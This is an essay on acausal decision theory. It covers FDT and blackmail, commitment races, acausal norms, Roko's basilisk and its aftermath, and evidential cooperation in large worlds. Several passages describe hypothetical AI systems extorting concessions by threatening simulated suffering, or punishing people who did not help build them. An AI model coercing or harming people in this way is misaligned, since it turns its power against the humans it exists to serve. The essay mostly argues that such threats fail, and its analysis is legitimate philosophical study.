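In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed the FDT paper for a journal, calls FDT's advice about blackmail insane. He imagines someone who would be ruined if an indiscretion became public, and who can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible. The victim is certain never to face a similar choice again, so paying will not encourage further blackmail. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. People who refuse to pay may rarely be blackmailed, but this person already has been and can no longer avoid it.

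The payoffs limit how often this objection applies. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, a follower of FDT refuses to pay $1 only if the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. She pays if the blackmailer's predictions are wrong once in a thousand cases. Schwarz's example therefore describes a very unlucky person in a population that does well overall. He still has a point, because this person knows she is the unlucky one.

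A commenter under Schwarz's post replies that if the blackmailer is infallible, nobody who refuses ever gets a letter, and if he is fallible, CDT does better in fewer cases than FDT does. Schwarz accepts that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average, but he doesn't think the average is the right test. He would compare how well the theories do across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about, though he admits that he cannot prove this test is better. Another commenter, under *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory*, claims that a trivial calculation shows that winning agents do not give in to blackmail. The calculation is easy if one averages over everyone who might have received a letter, but the two sides disagree about whether to do that.

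A reader quotes another reply to Schwarz, that the person holding the letter may be only a hypothetical version of herself whom the blackmailer is considering. If she refuses, the real version never gets a letter. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. His answer seems right if the blackmailer predicts people by reasoning about them in the abstract, but less obvious if the blackmailer runs detailed simulations, since a simulated person might be just as sure of being real.

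Schwarz also doubts that FDT is well defined. A follower of FDT has to imagine that a mathematical function gives an output it does not give. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false statement of this kind, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to calculate probabilities under such a supposition. This problem is especially serious for acausal threats, because a target would have to estimate how an unknown AI's prediction would differ if the target's decision procedure gave another answer, and no accepted method exists for doing so.

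Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does best only in "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends on what the agent does and not on which theory it uses to decide. They admit they have no precise definition of fairness, and Schwarz thinks their notion is tailored to FDT. However fairness is defined, an AI that threatens everyone who hates suffering, without predicting what they will do, responds to their values instead of their behaviour, so the claimed advantage of FDT does not extend to such an AI.

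Schwarz suggests that agents can get the benefits of refusal without FDT if they follow CDT but have a vengeful streak. An agent that would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than submit will prefer to refuse. This might work for someone protecting a reputation, but a suffering-focused agent would have to care more about not submitting than about preventing suffering on an astronomical scale, which would hardly leave it suffering-focused.

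Refusing some of the time can be enough to deter a threat. The blackmailer in the mechanical case stands to gain $1,000 and to lose $1,000,000, so she loses money on average if the target refuses more than about 0.1 percent of the time. If she knows that the target refuses in one case out of 500, chosen by a random draw she cannot predict, she has no reason to make the threat. If a letter comes by mistake, the target loses about $3,000 on average instead of $1,000,000. This works only because the blackmailer stands to lose far more than she could gain. A threatener that gains 100 units from a concession and spends 1 unit on causing harm will be deterred only by targets that refuse at least 99 percent of the time.

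### Targets that the threatener cannot tell apart

A firm policy of refusal may not protect a target if others give in and the threatener cannot tell who will. In the previous section's illustration, an AI threatened 1,000 targets, 20 gave in, and the AI made a net gain of 1,020 units after carrying out 980 threats. If one of those 20 starts refusing, the AI still gains 919 units and carries out 981 threats. At least 11 of the 20 would have to start refusing before the AI made a loss and had no reason to threaten anyone.

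Things therefore get slightly worse if one target switches to refusing, but 11 targets switching together would prevent all the threats. Under EDT or FDT, a target might treat its own choice as deciding for others who reason the same way. That helps only if those others include enough targets who would otherwise give in. A target that has always refused may be strongly correlated with the other 979 refusers, but their refusals haven't deterred the AI.

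If the AI can tell the two groups apart, it threatens only the 20 who give in, collects its 2,000 units and carries out no threats. Refusers who care only about themselves are then safe. Refusers with universe-wide values still have to worry about how the AI uses the extorted resources and about suffering elsewhere caused by threats against other targets. For them, a policy of refusal succeeds only if it makes extortion rarer overall.

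### Commitment races

A threatener can also commit to punishing refusal without first checking whether the target will refuse. Suppose the farmer who demands 5 for not burning the barn can commit in this way, and the neighbour can commit to never paying. Each cell of the table gives the farmer's payoff first and the neighbour's second.

| | The neighbour pays if threatened | The neighbour has bound himself to refuse |
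|---|---|---|
| **The farmer has bound himself to burn the barn if refused** | 5, −5 | −1, −10 |
| **The farmer makes no threat** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the farmer learns that the neighbour has already bound himself, he makes no threat. If the neighbour learns that the farmer has already bound himself, he does better to pay 5 than to lose 10. Each therefore wants to bind himself before he finds out what the other has done, but if both do this, the barn burns.

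Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that consequentialists, meaning agents that choose only by expected consequences and do not care how their present options arose, can get caught in races of this kind, with disastrous results. Such an agent gives in to a threatener that has already committed itself, even if it did so maliciously, because the malice is in the past. Kokotajlo described his claims as strong, vaguely stated and weakly held, though he wrote in September 2020 that the problem was among the most important things to think about.

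Distant agents have no shared clock, so acting first means committing before you have worked out what the other agent will do. This gives an advantage to the agent that has thought less. A target that works out that an AI has committed to punishing refusal has a reason to give in, which it would not have if it had never thought about the AI. Both sides are therefore tempted to commit while they know very little, which is when they are most likely to make a bad commitment.

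An updateless agent acts as if it had bound itself from the start, but it can still face the problem. It follows the policy that looked best given its initial beliefs, and two agents can begin with different beliefs. Suppose an updateless farmer initially believes that 90 percent of neighbours pay when they face a committed threatener, so he expects to gain 4.4 by committing himself. An updateless neighbour initially believes that 90 percent of farmers make no threat against someone who will refuse, and that all of them threaten someone who will pay. He expects to lose 1 by refusing and 5 by paying. The farmer therefore commits to his threat and the neighbour to refusing. Neither changes course on learning about the other, so the farmer ends up with −1 and the neighbour with −10.

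An agent that revises its policy after learning about others avoids this outcome but becomes easier to exploit. An agent intelligent enough to make acausal threats may also be intelligent enough to find a good compromise, but being good at problems that involve no other agents does not guarantee this. An AI system could also lock in a commitment before it was able to think the problem through. People or AI systems who are in contact could agree on a waiting period before commitments become binding, so that everyone can see the others' plans and reconsider. Agents in unreachable regions cannot make such an agreement, although they might independently adopt similar policies.

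Nobody has observed a commitment race between advanced AI systems, let alone between distant civilisations, so the argument rests on simple games. In these games, one possible outcome is that nobody threatens because everyone refuses to give in. But an outcome in which everyone threatens and everyone gives in can be equally stable. The most suffering occurs when threateners expect targets to give in, while targets expect their refusal to prevent threats.

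### Telling threats from hard bargains

To refuse threats, the target has to be able to tell them from trades, which requires knowing what the other agent would do if no deal were possible. This is difficult with a factory owner who pollutes a river, and much harder with a distant AI that the target knows about only by inference.

Suppose an AI's most efficient way to achieve its goals involves running simulations that contain a great deal of suffering, but it would switch to a less efficient method if agents elsewhere helped advance its goals. This is a trade, and a suffering-focused agent that mistakes it for a threat and refuses will miss a chance to prevent the suffering. But if that agent accepts every offer of this form, other AIs may choose cruel methods to be rewarded for giving them up. Both mistakes lead to more suffering, and a distant agent may be unable to tell whether an offer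 is a trade or a threat.

Two agents can also agree that they are trading and still disagree about the terms. Suppose Alice and Bob can share $100 if they agree on how to divide it and otherwise get nothing. Alice demands $60, and Bob thinks $50 each is fair. If Bob refuses any demand above $50 as extortion, and Alice refuses any offer below $60 for the same reason, both get nothing. A strict policy against extortion can thus prevent agreements between agents who only wanted a fair deal.

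Bob could instead accept the demand for $60 with a probability slightly below five-sixths. Alice then expects slightly less than $50, so she gains nothing by demanding more than Bob thinks is fair, and they usually reach an agreement. If she demanded $90, he would accept slightly less than five-ninths of the time. This kind of policy wastes little when they disagree slightly about fairness, and more as the disagreement grows. Bob still needs another way to decide what a fair share is, and Alice must know roughly how he will respond.

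### Broad norms instead of pairwise threats

These difficulties arise when one threatener faces one target or a group of targets. Andrew Critch (2023), in *Acausal normalcy*, argues against focusing on such pairwise dealings. An agent that can reason about one distant civilisation can reason about many, so it makes more sense to ask what they would all value than to bargain with each separately. Critch also expects civilisations to have some influence over what this wider acausal society tolerates, since they could refuse certain kinds of trade, much as countries impose embargoes.

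Critch thinks norms about respecting boundaries are especially likely to be widespread. Boundaries here are separations such as cell membranes, skin, garden fences and national borders, and respecting them means getting consent from whoever is on the other side. Under these norms, a civilisation should get our consent before it fills our surroundings with copies of itself. Someone who is allowed to influence another's beliefs should provide true and helpful ones. Critch compares the search for such norms to moral philosophy, in which people have long asked what any reflective being ought to do.

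Extortion would be less attractive if enough civilisations were willing to punish it or to stop trading with extortionists. A commenter under *Acausal normalcy* mentions a fictional version of this idea, in which agents coordinate to avoid, and perhaps actively prevent, the worst outcomes by each other's values. That would protect against threats more directly than a norm about boundaries, because a threatener that creates suffering on its own territory never crosses the target's border. One could argue that it still violates the boundaries of the minds it creates, or that it tries to influence the target's decisions without consent, but the civilisations would have to agree on those further claims.

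Wei Dai, another commenter, asks why civilisations would settle on norms instead of working out what they ultimately want and merging their utility functions into one. Critch replies that merging is risky, because the parties have to decide whether to add or multiply their utilities, and one of them may have exaggerated its preferences to get a larger share. They would need norms about when and how to merge before they could do it safely. This is a good argument that norms come before merging, but it does not show that those norms would forbid extortion.

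Wei Dai's other, more damaging objection is that if most civilisations lose control of the AI systems they build, much of the acausal economy may consist of AIs with goals nobody intended. Another commenter expects the most aggressive expansionists to control the most resources. Critch does not claim that AIs would automatically discover or obey these norms, and warns readers not to expect the norms to solve AI safety.

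A later review of *Acausal normalcy* agrees that abstract reasoning matters more than literal simulation and that it helps to think about the acausal economy as a whole. The reviewer is less convinced by its account of what the norms would be. Human morality reflects the circumstances of life on Earth, and other civilisations might share a norm we would never guess, such as a prohibition on logarithmic spirals. Very powerful agents may also have little reason to be considerate, because they have less to fear from others. The reviewer also doubts that the proofs Critch describes are a good model of how agents would reach agreement, since searching for proofs is intractable and nobody knows how to extend the results far beyond simple prisoner's dilemmas.

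Critch's *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026) gives a more careful account of how very different civilisations might converge on moral judgements. It starts with a type of puzzle associated with the economist Thomas Schelling. Two people have to meet in Paris during the day tomorrow but cannot communicate, and Critch guesses that most readers will choose the Eiffel Tower at noon. If ten strangers join the game and everyone knows that they are all trying to choose the same place, each player can be more confident in the obvious answer and more willing to make the trip.

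Critch then imagines asking all plausible civilisations a moral question, such as whether lying is bad, when each knows that the others are trying to give the most common answer. Norms that help civilisations survive and grow at increasingly large scales are the natural candidates for that answer. Critch distinguishes the most common answer from the morally correct one. The most common answer also doesn't necessarily predict behaviour, because most civilisations might answer that extortion is bad and some of them might still extort others when they benefit from it.

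The wording of the question could also change the answer. A commenter under *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* points out that a civilisation that steals from outsiders might agree that stealing is bad, but would find it more natural to ask separately about stealing from members of the group and stealing from everyone else. It might then expect the common answers to be "bad" and "good" respectively. The same could happen with extortion. Civilisations that regularly deal with each other would have good reason to prohibit it among themselves, while leaving their members free to extort anyone too weak or distant to take part.

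## Roko's basilisk and whether people today can be targets

Roko's basilisk is the best-known example of an acausal threat, and its supposed targets are people alive today. It is named after the legendary creature that kills with a glance, because merely hearing the argument supposedly puts a person in danger.

### What Roko argued

On 23 July 2010, a user called Roko posted the argument on LessWrong, a community blog that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. Yudkowsky's research institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hoped at the time for a powerful AI that would pursue what humanity would want after better-informed reflection, a goal Yudkowsky called coherent extrapolated volition.

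Roko suggested that such an AI might punish people who had known about existential risks and had not given all their disposable income to reducing them. The prospect of punishment would make people give more, which would make a good future more likely. He thought the AI would especially target people who had considered this possibility, because they were better able to anticipate its policy. The future might then be wonderful for people who had ignored existential risks and a living hell for the less generous half of those who had worked on them.

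Since the donors would have decided long before the AI existed, Roko relied on timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT that Yudkowsky was developing. LessWrong's wiki page *Roko's basilisk* explains the idea with Alice and an AI called Bob that nobody has built yet. Bob's code makes him produce things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. Alice has an exact copy of this code, so Bob's policy can influence her before he exists.

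Roko concluded that nobody should build such an AI. In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015), Rob Bensinger quotes a commenter who objected that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates, not more donations. Roko answered that he sided with the mob. He wanted to replace coherent extrapolated volition with a goal that would not let an AI threaten people who reduce existential risks.

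Roko also proposed a cheap way for donors to escape the threat. If the many-worlds interpretation is true, anyone who buys a lottery ticket wins in some branch, so a donor who firmly commits to giving away the winnings makes a large donation in that branch.

### The deletion and the press

According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, a hostile account of the affair, Yudkowsky deleted the post and its comments within four hours and banned the topic for about five years. In an angry comment, he called Roko an idiot and wrote that superintelligences could have a motive to carry out blackmail only if someone thought about them in enough detail. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to try this knew enough detail, and he wasn't sure that he did either. Roko had mentioned a person at the institute who had terrible nightmares about the idea, and Yudkowsky claimed in his deletion notice that the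 post had psychologically damaged some readers.

Many outsiders took the deletion as proof that Yudkowsky believed the argument, which he later denied. He thought it obvious that Roko's AI would not torture anyone, but he feared that some variant of the argument might work and saw no benefit in spreading it. He also called removing the post a huge mistake. His explanation fits his original comment, in which he had already advised people to ignore all acausal blackmail. But he also claimed in that comment that Roko had potentially given superintelligences more motive to do extremely evil things, so it was easy to misunderstand him.

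The community did not broadly accept the argument. Bensinger writes that other users promptly rejected it. According to LessWrong, their main objection was that an AI would have no reason to follow through on the threat once it existed. Both accounts come from LessWrong's side, and the deletion made them hard for outsiders to check. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* describes commenters who believed that reading the post had put them in more danger. Most likely a few people were frightened and most were unconvinced. The LessWrong user Gwern similarly estimated that only a few took the idea very seriously. Critics who claim wide acceptance have cited no evidence beyond the moderation.

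A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor of a wiki article about LessWrong wrote that the forum's users "really do believe that". In 2014, David Auerbach described them in *Slate* as "freaked out", under a headline calling the basilisk the most terrifying thought experiment of all time.

Other writers also reversed Roko's conclusion. Roko had argued that an AI of this kind would punish people and that we should therefore not build it. In the popular version, the AI is coming anyway, so we should help. RationalWiki introduced the basilisk as an argument used to get people to donate money, though Bensinger points out that nobody has cited an example of anyone using it this way. *Business Insider* drew the moral that people had better help the robots. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* describes an all-powerful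 AI that might punish us for eternity if we don't help to create it, but this summary doesn't indicate that Roko's AI was supposed to be benevolent.

The ban attracted much of this attention, and Bensinger considers it a demonstrably ineffective way to teach people to handle dangerous information. A commenter under his post notes that nobody hears about suppression that works, so this one failure is weak evidence about suppression in general.

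### Whether a living person can know enough

Bob can blackmail Alice because she has his code, but a living person has only a vague idea of what a future superintelligence might be like and can't check whether it would punish anyone. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to become a target even by trying.

A future AI benefits from punishing people only if its actual policy affects what they do. Suppose that 2 percent of the people who imagine such an AI help to build it, that each helper provides it with 100 units of resources, and that punishing each person who doesn't help uses 1 unit. Punishment then uses an average of 0.98 units per person who imagines the AI. To recover these resources, the policy must raise the share of helpers by at least 0.98 percentage points. Nearly half of the helpers must therefore be people who would not have helped an AI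 that would not carry out the punishment.

A defender of the basilisk can reply that people don't need to understand the whole AI, because most of its mind has no bearing on whether it punishes. A weak chess player can't predict a strong program's moves but can predict that it would usually rather lose a pawn than a queen. This is a good reply to the claim that the target must simulate the AI in full. But people know the rules of chess and have watched such programs play, whereas nobody has observed a superintelligence deciding whether to punish its non-supporters. Equally simple reasoning also leads to the opposite prediction, that the AI would save its resources because it would know that people in the past could not check whether it punished anyone.

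Another reply is that punishment might take almost none of a superintelligence's resources. If punishing someone used only a ten-thousandth of a unit, the policy would be worthwhile even if it turned one person in a million into a helper. This is the best reason not to be completely certain that the threat fails. But the policy would still gain nothing if it had no effect on people or drove them away. The commenter on Roko's post expected a mob, and people with good evidence that an AI would torture its non-supporters would have a strong reason to stop anyone from building it.

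### Whether the AI would have a reason to punish

Once the AI exists, it gains nothing by punishing people for past decisions, so it would punish them only if it were bound by a policy, for example because it is updateless. But it would adopt such a policy only if it expected the policy to influence someone, and it has little reason to expect that of people who cannot check what it does.

Roko's AI was also supposed to share human values, which include a strong objection to torture. Yudkowsky saw about zero probability that a friendly AI would torture people for not helping it, and said he would build a different AI if he expected otherwise. Roko thought the punishment would be unjust but justified on utilitarian grounds. More than 150,000 people die every day, and an AI that arrived sooner could save some of them.

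Later versions of the argument don't assume that the AI is benevolent. It might want almost anything, and it punishes people so that AIs like it will exist in more of the possible worlds. This avoids Yudkowsky's objection, but it requires the AI to care about its chances of existing across possible worlds even though it already exists in its own, and a powerful AI need not care about that. The AI could save resources by punishing people in only one in a thousand of the worlds where it exists, chosen at random, but the expected punishment would then also be a thousand times smaller unless the AI made each punishment correspondingly worse.

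A commenter on LessWrong's page mentions that the AI might have a more ordinary motive for hurting people, to establish its credibility. This would be a causal reason, since it would frighten the AI's living opponents. But punishing some of those opponents would frighten the rest more effectively than punishing somebody who failed to donate decades earlier.

If the target has died, the AI has to punish a reconstruction. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* argues that an accurate reconstruction would require data that no longer exist, and that the threat is meaningless to anyone who does not regard a copy as themselves. These are good reasons for many people not to fear for themselves, but they don't help people who are still alive when the AI is built, or people who would care about the suffering of any simulated mind, even an inaccurate copy.

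### Whether a person could know what to do

Rival agents could make conflicting demands, as the AIs in different versions of the basilisk already do. Roko's AI wanted people to donate to reduce existential risks, while the AI in many later versions wants people to build it as soon as possible. A donation to a group that tries to slow down AI development might meet the first demand but violate the second.

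A person has no reliable way to work out which possible AI's demand to obey. The basilisk's fame among worried people has little influence on which AI anyone builds, so it is a weak reason to treat the basilisk as a natural focal point. All the AIs humans might build may share an interest in humans building AI, but any two with different goals are also rivals, since helping one into existence may prevent the other.

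Some people are unmoved by this because the punishment would be so terrible that even a tiny chance of it seems unacceptable. Roko himself later mentioned a probability of about 1 in 500. The relevant quantity, however, is how much helping would change the probability. Let *p* be the chance of punishment for a person who refuses and *p*′ the chance for a person who helps. If *L* is how bad the punishment would be and *D* is the harm done by helping, then helping is worthwhile only when

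(*p* − *p*′) · *L* > *D*.

If a person cannot tell whether *p* is larger or smaller than *p*′, a larger *L* gives them no more reason to help than to refuse. *D* could be enormous, because hurrying a dangerous AI into existence might itself cause vast suffering. Suffering-focused people have particular reason to consider this.

### Declining to reason further

A person can also stop thinking about such agents, as Yudkowsky's original comment recommended, and ignore any acausal blackmail they do think of, which the comment also recommended. Nobody has formally worked out a decision theory that accepts good trades and is immune to blackmail, as LessWrong acknowledges, but a person doesn't need one to go on with ordinary life.

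Thinking about a threat does not by itself give anyone a reason to carry it out, though people who have thought about the basilisk for months sometimes fear that it is too late for them. If a person has read every version of the argument and behaves as before, a policy of punishing that person would have achieved nothing. A frightened person might give in later, but they would be responding to an imagined AI rather than a real AI's policy.

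### Distress and what to do about it

Roko later wrote that he wished he had never come across the ideas that led him to the basilisk. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* reports serious distress even among people who were fairly sure the problem was silly, and describes LessWrong users who tried to work out how to erase traces of themselves so that no AI could reconstruct them.

Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, wrote *Worrying less about acausal extortion* for people who are afraid of the basilisk or something similar. About once a month, the moderators hear from a new user with this fear. Other users explain why the threat fails, but the new user thinks of an exception they did not cover, and no explanation is ever enough. Raemon's impression is that these people are often caught in a loop of anxiety that further analysis keeps going.

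The advice is therefore mostly about anxiety. Raemon recommends sleep, exercise, time with friends, another absorbing interest and talking to a therapist. Raemon also suggests that anyone with persistent, intrusive thoughts about the subject consider asking a psychiatrist about depression or an anxiety disorder, and guesses that this is relevant to more than 30 percent of people who have been anxious about it for over a month. These suggestions are first guesses, since Raemon had not seen anyone go from very worried to not worried. But Raemon knows roughly 100 people who take acausal trade seriously and are not troubled by the prospect of extortion.

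A commenter correctly objects that managing someone's feelings does not answer the argument, and a person's anxiety is no evidence for or against it. The advice is still sensible, because nobody knows of anything a worried person could do that would reliably reduce the supposed danger, and worrying longer is unlikely to help them find something.

### Agents that know more than people do

Another commenter agrees that extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but worries about what will happen once advanced AI exists. People are protected mainly by their ignorance, and two advanced AI systems that could examine each other's code would lack that protection. If people had put such a system in charge of their interests, a threat against it could harm what they care about, even though they could not have been direct targets themselves. Conflicting demands or a policy of refusal might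 still protect the system.

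## Whether one agent's choice is evidence about a distant agent's choice

Acausal extortion requires a threatener and a target that know a lot about each other, which is the main reason people today make poor targets. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) requires less knowledge. A person who promotes the values of distant strangers needs her decision to be evidence that many of them will likewise promote hers, but she doesn't have to predict what any particular stranger will do.

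*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a list of replies to common objections, defends ECL as a combination of two reasonable ideas, cooperation between agents who think alike and a very large universe. But ECL also requires that agents with different values think alike, which neither idea guarantees.

### Hofstadter's donation game

Douglas Hofstadter popularized the idea of cooperating with people who think alike through an experiment he ran with friends and colleagues and described in 1983. Oesterheld (2017) uses a simplified version to introduce ECL in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*. In this version, Hofstadter sends the same letter to 20 people, who cannot communicate with each other, and each replies with C (cooperate) or D (defect). Sending C adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other 19 players, while sending D adds $5 to the player's own payoff. They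 play only once, and each cares only about her own money.

| | The other 19 all cooperate | The other 19 all defect |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | $38 | $0 |
| **You defect** | $43 | $5 |

If *k* of the others cooperate, you get 2*k* dollars by cooperating and 2*k* + 5 dollars by defecting, so defecting is $5 better whatever *k* is. Yet if all 20 players reason like this, they get $5 each instead of the $38 each they would get if they all cooperated.

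If the other 19 were exact copies of you, you would in effect be choosing between $38 and $5, much as in the prisoner's dilemma against a copy. Oesterheld argues that small differences hardly change this. Even if one copy has forgotten a childhood memory and another receives the letter in a different typeface, you can still expect nearly all of them to choose as you do, unless the differences affect how they reason about the game.

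Hofstadter's players were not copies of each other, but he had told them that he picked them for their rationality, and he thought this was enough for them to reach the same answer. He wrote that schoolchildren don't choose what 507 divided by 13 is but figure it out, and all who do the sum correctly get 39. Likewise, if cooperating is the rational answer to the letter, every rational player will work that out. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

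The analogy is weak because people agree on how to divide numbers but not on how to make decisions, as the dispute over Newcomb's problem shows. Oesterheld prefers to base the argument on how similarly agents decide, which is a matter of degree. He doubts that the similarity is often very strong in practice, and writes that even if he received such a letter, he would not treat his decision as settling what the others did.

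He also thinks that superrationality has few uses on Earth, because we usually have better evidence about other people than our own choices. He illustrates this with a devious postal clerk. You take a postcard marked C to the post office, where the clerk reads it and tells you that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. The clerk has seen years of replies and is almost never wrong. You can now expect $2 if you cooperate and $7 if you defect, and you learn nothing new about the others from your own choice, so a follower of EDT defects. You later find out that the clerk told every player something similar, which is why nearly all of them defected.

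An updateless player would cooperate despite the clerk's news, because cooperating whatever the clerk says looked like the best policy before the clerk spoke. If the other players reason the same way, the clerk will have better news to give. For ordinary followers of EDT, though, ignorance about other agents is an advantage. People on Earth have no direct evidence about whether any distant civilisation cooperates, so their own decisions may be the best evidence they have.

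### What makes two decisions correlate

A decision is evidence about what other agents decide only to the extent that they have the same reasons for it. In another of Oesterheld's examples, Anna injures her right arm and bandages it with her left hand. If Bob then injures his left arm, Anna's choice is evidence that he will bandage his left arm rather than his right, although that is a different movement from hers. It is not evidence that uninjured people will start wearing bandages.

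If you cooperate because of an argument about correlated decisions, your choice is little evidence about what agents who have never heard the argument, or who reject it, will do. Oesterheld gives the example of a donation game against 19 people who make fun of superrationality whenever they can, in which cooperating would be futile.

The same principle prevents players from making exceptions for themselves. A player called Dennis might like the rational policy to be "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis", since he would then get $43. Nobody else has a reason to favour Dennis. His real reason for the exception is that he wants to defect while everyone else cooperates, and the other players have the same reason to exempt themselves. If he acts on it, he should expect them to defect too.

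Distant agents face different choices from ours, which makes it hard to tell what counts as the same decision. A person on Earth might decide which charity to support while a distant civilisation decides what to do with a galaxy. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) therefore treats ECL as a bargaining problem with incomplete information, in which agents are uncertain about each other's values and circumstances. *Asymmetric ECL* (Finnveden) suggests counting very general mental steps as actions, such as thinking a certain thought or adopting a certain decision procedure. A donation to a particular charity may have no counterpart in the distant civilisation, but a resolution to be more inclined to promote the values of agents whose decisions are correlated with one's own clearly has one.

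This helps only if the agents keep their resolutions. If a person resolves to promote values other than her own but decides afresh at each opportunity whether to do so, her later decisions depend on details of her own situation, so they may be only weak evidence about agents in other situations. The argument is stronger if agents can commit themselves in advance and if the general commitment occurs naturally to many different kinds of agent.

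### How weak correlations add up

Let *d* be the amount by which your cooperating raises the probability that each other player cooperates. In the 20-player game, cooperating costs you $5 and raises your expected payment from the others by 19 × $2 × *d*. Under EDT, you should therefore cooperate if *d* is above 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. That is a lot to expect of 19 strangers, but the threshold falls as the number of players grows.

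Oesterheld applies this to the universe. Suppose that 99.99 percent of agents make decisions that don't correlate with yours, perhaps because they have never thought about the matter, and that the remaining 0.01 percent amount to a billion agents. If your cooperating makes each of that billion 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, you can expect 10 million more cooperators. Your help will also reach many agents who never help anyone else, but Oesterheld argues that this doesn't matter as long as there are enough correlated agents.

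Multiplying a tiny probability by a huge number may remind readers of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. However unlikely he is to be honest, he can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile. Most people think this reasoning goes wrong, because you will almost certainly lose your wallet and get nothing in return.

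According to Oesterheld, the benefit of ECL usually does not depend on a single unlikely event. He gives the example of a box of 1,000,000 balls, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue. Any one ball is probably not blue, but the box almost certainly contains between 900 and 1,100 blue balls. Similarly, if each of a billion agents has an independent 1 percent chance of being influenced, you can be confident that many others cooperate along with you.

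The comparison works only if the chances are mostly independent, but some of the uncertainty about ECL affects every distant agent at once. Suppose you think there is a 1 percent chance that all billion agents decide as you do and a 99 percent chance that your decision is no evidence about any of them. The expected number of additional cooperators is still 10 million, but you will most likely get none, as with the mugger. Doubts about whether EDT is correct or the universe is large also apply to all the agents together. Oesterheld acknowledges that his reply does not help people who doubt the underlying assumptions. ECL therefore resembles Pascal's mugging more closely for people who mainly doubt those assumptions.

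### Whether some correlations are negative

Your cooperating could also be evidence that some agents defect. If there were many such agents, cooperating might do more harm than good.

Oesterheld finds negative correlation between agents' decisions implausible. Suppose you think that 0.1 percent of the evolved agents who have considered ECL decide to cooperate, and you then learn that one of them, picked at random, cooperates. You would probably raise your estimate slightly. If agents were negatively correlated, you would have to lower it. An agent might reason exactly as you do and then do the opposite, but evolution would be unlikely to favour such an agent.

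Oesterheld argues that agents can't benefit from making their decisions negatively correlated with others' so that everyone else cooperates while they defect. An agent whose decision isn't correlated with anyone's gains nothing this way, since it can already defect. An agent whose decision is positively correlated with others' would have to expect them to do the same thing. He compares the idea to resolving to say the hundredth digit of π and then saying "six" in the hope of making the digit a six.

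There is also a mathematical limit on how negative the correlations within a group can be, but not on how positive. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same thing.

To make this precise for a group of *n* agents, write 1 if an agent cooperates and 0 if it defects. The variance of such a quantity, a measure of how uncertain it is, can be at most 1/4. The covariance of two agents' decisions is positive if they tend to go together and negative if they tend to differ. The variance of the total number of cooperators equals the sum of the *n* individual variances plus the covariances of all *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs, and a variance cannot be negative. So the covariances can add up to no less than −*n*/4, and their average must be at least

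−1/(4(*n* − 1)).

The average covariance between two agents' choices can be as high as 1/4. With a million agents, an average agent's covariances with all the others therefore add up to between −0.25 and about 250,000. If all the agents are equally likely to cooperate, then at the lower limit an average agent's cooperation reduces the expected number of other cooperators by at most one. At the upper limit, all the others make the same choice as that agent.

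Oesterheld cautiously concludes from this that if you are unsure whether the correlations are positive or negative, you might act as if they were mostly positive, because your choice makes little difference otherwise. He adds that the details of the argument, and whether it works, depend on how likely you think each pattern of correlation is.

ECL would still fail under one pattern of correlation that satisfies his limit. Suppose that half of all agents share your values and always do as you do, while the other half have different values and always do the opposite. The positive and negative covariances nearly cancel, and their average is exactly the minimum that the formula allows. If you cooperate, everyone who shares your values gives up something for the other half, and the other half does nothing in return. It is hard to think of a reason why agents would be correlated this way, so the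 pattern is not a serious worry in itself. But it shows that the average correlation is the wrong measure for ECL. The important comparison is between your correlation with agents who share your values and your correlation with agents who do not.

### Agents who share your values

When an agent who shares your values cooperates, it uses resources to promote other values, so yours are promoted less. Only agents with different values can benefit you by cooperating in return. If your decision is evidence mainly about agents who share your values, cooperating is evidence that your values will be promoted less overall.

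Suppose that you and every other agent can either produce 1 unit of value by your own lights or *b* units by the lights of agents with different values. Let *N*ₛ be the number of distant agents who share your values and *N*ₒ the number who have the other values. Your cooperating raises the probability that an agent in the first group cooperates by *s*, and in the second group by *o*. Ignoring the single unit that you yourself give up, cooperating is good for your values when *o* · *N*ₒ · *b* > *s* · *N*ₛ, which is the same as

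*o*/*s* > *N*ₛ/(*N*ₒ · *b*).

If the groups are equally large and your decision is as much evidence about one as about the other, cooperating is worthwhile whenever *b* is above 1. If your decision is only a tenth as much evidence about agents with other values, *b* must be above 10.

Doubling the size of the universe doubles both *N*ₛ and *N*ₒ, which leaves the condition unchanged. Large numbers of agents can make up for correlations that are weak with everyone, but not for correlations that are much weaker with agents who have other values than with agents who share one's own.

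There is good reason to expect such an imbalance, because when two agents decide alike, the most likely explanation is that they have similar origins, such as similar genes, upbringing or training, and these also tend to produce similar values. Similarly, two animals that look and behave almost exactly alike usually share a common ancestry, although unrelated species do sometimes evolve the same features. A woman's decisions after lunch are also far more likely to match her own decisions before lunch than those of a superrational alien, and she had the same values before lunch as after it.

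Accepting the same decision theory probably doesn't make up for having different origins. Two followers of EDT will still decide differently if they have seen different evidence or draw different conclusions from the same evidence. For example, one who thinks distant agents are very unlike her will defect, while one who thinks they are much like her will cooperate. Human reasoning is also unstable, so the same person might accept or reject an argument depending on their mood and who makes it.

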